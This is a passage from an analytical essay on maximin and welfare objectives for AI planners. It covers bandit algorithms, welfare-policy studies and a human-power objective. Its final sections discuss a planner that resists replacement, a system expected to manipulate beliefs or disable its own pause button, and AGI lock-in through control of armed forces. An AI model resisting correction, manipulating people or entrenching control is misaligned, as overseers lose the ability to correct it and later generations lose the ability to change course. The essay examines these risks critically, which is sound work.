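Krishna and colleagues' algorithm first tries all the options at random, then chooses those that perform well more and more often. Lowering the parameter p puts more weight on the worst-off and shortens the trial phase. With two technologies, moving from p = −1 to p = −5 cuts this phase to a quarter of its length. Lowering p also weakens the algorithm's guarantee, which is a bound on how far the programme falls short of the best technology. Leaving other factors aside, after a million households the bound shrinks to about 3% of its initial size when p is −1, but only to about 50% when p is −5.

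When the objective is close enough to the pure minimum, no algorithm can make the shortfall disappear, even with two options, because what the programme learns later cannot help the first household. If one technology is worth 10 and the other 2, and the programme has no information about which is which, a random choice gives that household an expected value of 6.

*Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury, 2026) gives later, more encouraging results for objectives that stop short of the pure minimum. It describes each option by several features, so trying one option gives information about others. During the trial phase, the algorithm makes an informative choice half of the time and otherwise draws from a mixture of options with a guaranteed expected reward. With nine features, that reward is at least a tenth of the best available. For any fixed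 p, the shortfall eventually goes to zero, but this can take a very long time. With nine features and p = −4, the paper's bound requires roughly 100,000 times as many rounds as it does for an average.

A fixed floor permits more experiments than maximising the minimum. *Fiduciary Bandits* (2019) requires only that each person can expect at least as much as a default option would give. Suppose the default gives 5, an earlier trial found an option that gives 8, and an untested option has an expected value of 3. The system can offer people a 40% chance of the better option and a 60% chance of the untested one, because the expected value is still 5. A forward-looking maximin planner would instead give everyone 8 from then on, because the untested option is expected to give only 3.

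The planner could also experiment in a simulation, where nobody gets hurt. Nägele and colleagues' work on investment portfolios suggests how that might go wrong. They trained one agent to maximise the exact ratio of average return to volatility and another to maximise a common approximation. The first agent averaged a ratio of 13.3 on the training years, against 10.5 for the second, but on later years the two were about equal, at 0.51 and 0.53. Optimising the right objective more precisely does not help much if the future differs from the training data.

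### When helping the worst-off raises the average

*Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics* (Wu, Abebe and colleagues, 2025), a study of welfare programmes, gives a more favourable picture of concern for the worst-off. It models a population in which a planner can help a fixed number of people at each step. On average, a person who gets help gains f in welfare, and a person who does not loses g. Better-off people gain more from help, and poorer people lose more without it.

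A "Rawlsian" policy helps whoever has the lowest welfare at the time. A "utilitarian" policy helps whoever would gain the most right away or, in a simpler version, whoever is already best off. Wu and colleagues prove that the Rawlsian policy leads to long-run average welfare at least as high as the utilitarian policy does if two conditions hold. The planner must have enough resources to keep everyone's welfare from falling below zero, which they call the survival condition. The highest and lowest possible gains and losses must also be the same for everyone.

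Suppose there are ten people and the planner can help one at each step. Help adds 12 units for the poorest and up to 20 for the richest, while people who aren't helped lose between 1 unit for the poorest and 0.5 for the richest. The utilitarian policy ends up helping the same person at every step. That person gains 20 and the other nine lose 1 each, so the average rises by 1.1 per step. The Rawlsian policy rotates its help until everyone reaches the level where help adds 20 and those not helped lose only 0.5. The average then rises by 1.55 per step. Help eventually adds 20 units per step under both policies, so the Rawlsian policy's whole advantage comes from smaller losses among the people it isn't helping.

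The result reverses when resources are too scarce for any policy to keep everyone above zero. Concentrating help on a few people then keeps their welfare rising, whereas spreading it thinly lets everyone's welfare fall.

Wu and colleagues also simulated the policies with starting incomes from a US Census Bureau survey. The utilitarian policies led at first, but the Rawlsian ones overtook them after a few hundred steps. The researchers generated the gain and loss functions themselves, so the simulation illustrates the theorem but does not test whether real welfare behaves this way.

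This study measures the minimum over people at one date, not over generations. The planner also receives the same budget at every step and cannot save, so no generation has to give up consumption for a later one. The minimum can therefore rise without limit, while a maximin planner in the growth model keeps it constant. The study is good evidence against the assumption that helping the worst-off must lower the average, but it does not address the objection that maximin prevents investment.

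### Objectives that people have proposed for AI

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective that shares some of maximin's concerns. Their AI system would try to increase people's power, which they measure by how many different goals each person could achieve. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has one bit of power, and a person who can choose between four has two bits. If X_h is the number of such options for person h, the system's reward at each date is

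U = −(Σ 1/X_h)^η

with η slightly above 1. The system maximises the expected discounted sum of these rewards. The first part of the formula makes it averse to inequality between people. Taking away one person's last choice between two options costs more than the system could ever gain by giving extra options to one other person who already has a choice. The exponent η adds some aversion to inequality over time.

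But this objective would still let a poor society invest. For example, one person with two options might drop to one for a single period and then have four in every later period. With Heitzig and Potham's settings of η = 1.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, three periods with four options are enough to make up for the loss. Protecting a person's last option limits how far it can be traded for someone else's gain, but the person can still give up options now to have more later. As η rises without limit, the objective approaches a minimum over time, and the planner would again refuse to invest.

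Heitzig and Potham report only one experiment, in a small grid world with one robot and one human behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the human wanted to go. Because the experiment included only one human, it could not show how the system treats inequality between people. Heitzig and Potham also expect some worrying behaviour, including manipulating people's beliefs about one another, and they call for independent attempts to find flaws in the approach.

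Hauser (2025), in *Climate Change, Intergenerational Fairness, and the Promises and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence*, considers AI systems as planners for problems in which one generation's sacrifices benefit later ones. Hauser distinguishes AI participants, which follow existing rules, from AI planners, which design the rules. Hauser considers the planner's role more promising because AI participants have not raised cooperation much above what humans manage among themselves.

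The best evidence comes from an experiment by Raphael Koster and co-authors on sharing a common resource. Their AI planner learned from the behaviour of human players, then set the rules for new players. It sustained cooperation better than the human-designed rules in the comparison. It rewarded people in proportion to their contributions when the resource was small and shared the resource more equally as it grew. Hauser notes that the experiment had no intergenerational component and that studies of people interacting with AI have not yet focused on intergenerational problems.

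Hauser worries mainly that people alive today will do too little for the future, and an AI planner might be less biased towards the present generation. Whether a maximin planner would help depends on which generation would be worst off. Maximin requires the present generation to cut emissions if climate change would leave later generations poorer than the present one, but not if they will be richer despite the damage.

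### A planner that does not leave office

A human government that adopted maximin would probably not keep it for ever, because voters change their minds, officials retire, and new generations grow up with different values. If a government held the square-root economy at 1.9 for five generations and then gave up maximin, all the capital would still be there and later generations could start saving, so growth would only have been delayed. If an AI planner never changed its objective, the economy would stay at 1.9 and the loss would be permanent.

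Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) explains how an objective could last that long. Suppose a dominant power trains an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI system with a broad range of human abilities, to enforce a constitution. The power gives the system control of the police and armed forces and stores copies of it in many places. It can later reload the original to check that newer versions still have the same goals. Until now, death has limited how long any group could impose its values, but this arrangement would not depend on anyone's lifespan. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that AI supporters, unlike human ones, could be permanently loyal. Both arguments are about future technology, and neither concerns maximin in particular.

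Beliefs, as well as values, can become entrenched. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models people and AI systems that learn from each other. When their mutual trust exceeds a threshold that depends on the size of the group, they become confident in the same false answer. This happened in all 15 simulation runs just above the threshold. A society could become convinced in this way that its present standard of living was the best it could achieve, and a planner that refused experiments requiring sacrifices would be unlikely to produce evidence against this belief.

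Defenders of maximin have a good reply to part of this. With fixed technology, a maximin planner preserves what later generations would need to change course. In the irrigation example, it keeps the 7.88 units of capital, so a successor who took over after twenty generations could still finish the project. The discounting planner that consumed the capital would have about 2.5 units left by then. Even if nobody consumed anything, it would take nearly thirty generations to build that up to the 10 units the project needs. Long stagnation is easier to reverse than long decline, so maximin might be the safer objective for a temporary planner.

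The reply works only if someone can replace the planner, and a maximin planner would have a reason to prevent that. Its objective ranks a future in which a successor asks one generation to save for growth below one in which the planner stays in charge. The incentive to resist replacement follows from this ranking, though nobody has observed an AI system doing so for this reason. Heitzig and Potham's objective does better in one respect, because the ability to change course is a form of power. Their system would sometimes ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible, but they also expect that it might disable its own pause button if it judged itself very helpful.

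Permanence would help with some objectives. Planners with the mixed objective lose most of the benefit of growth by revising their plans, and binding commitments of the kind *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes could hold them to the original plan. But those commitments would also fix the weight on minimum welfare for people who had no part in choosing it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) warns that values written into governing systems are always incomplete and may persist after people's moral understanding has moved on.
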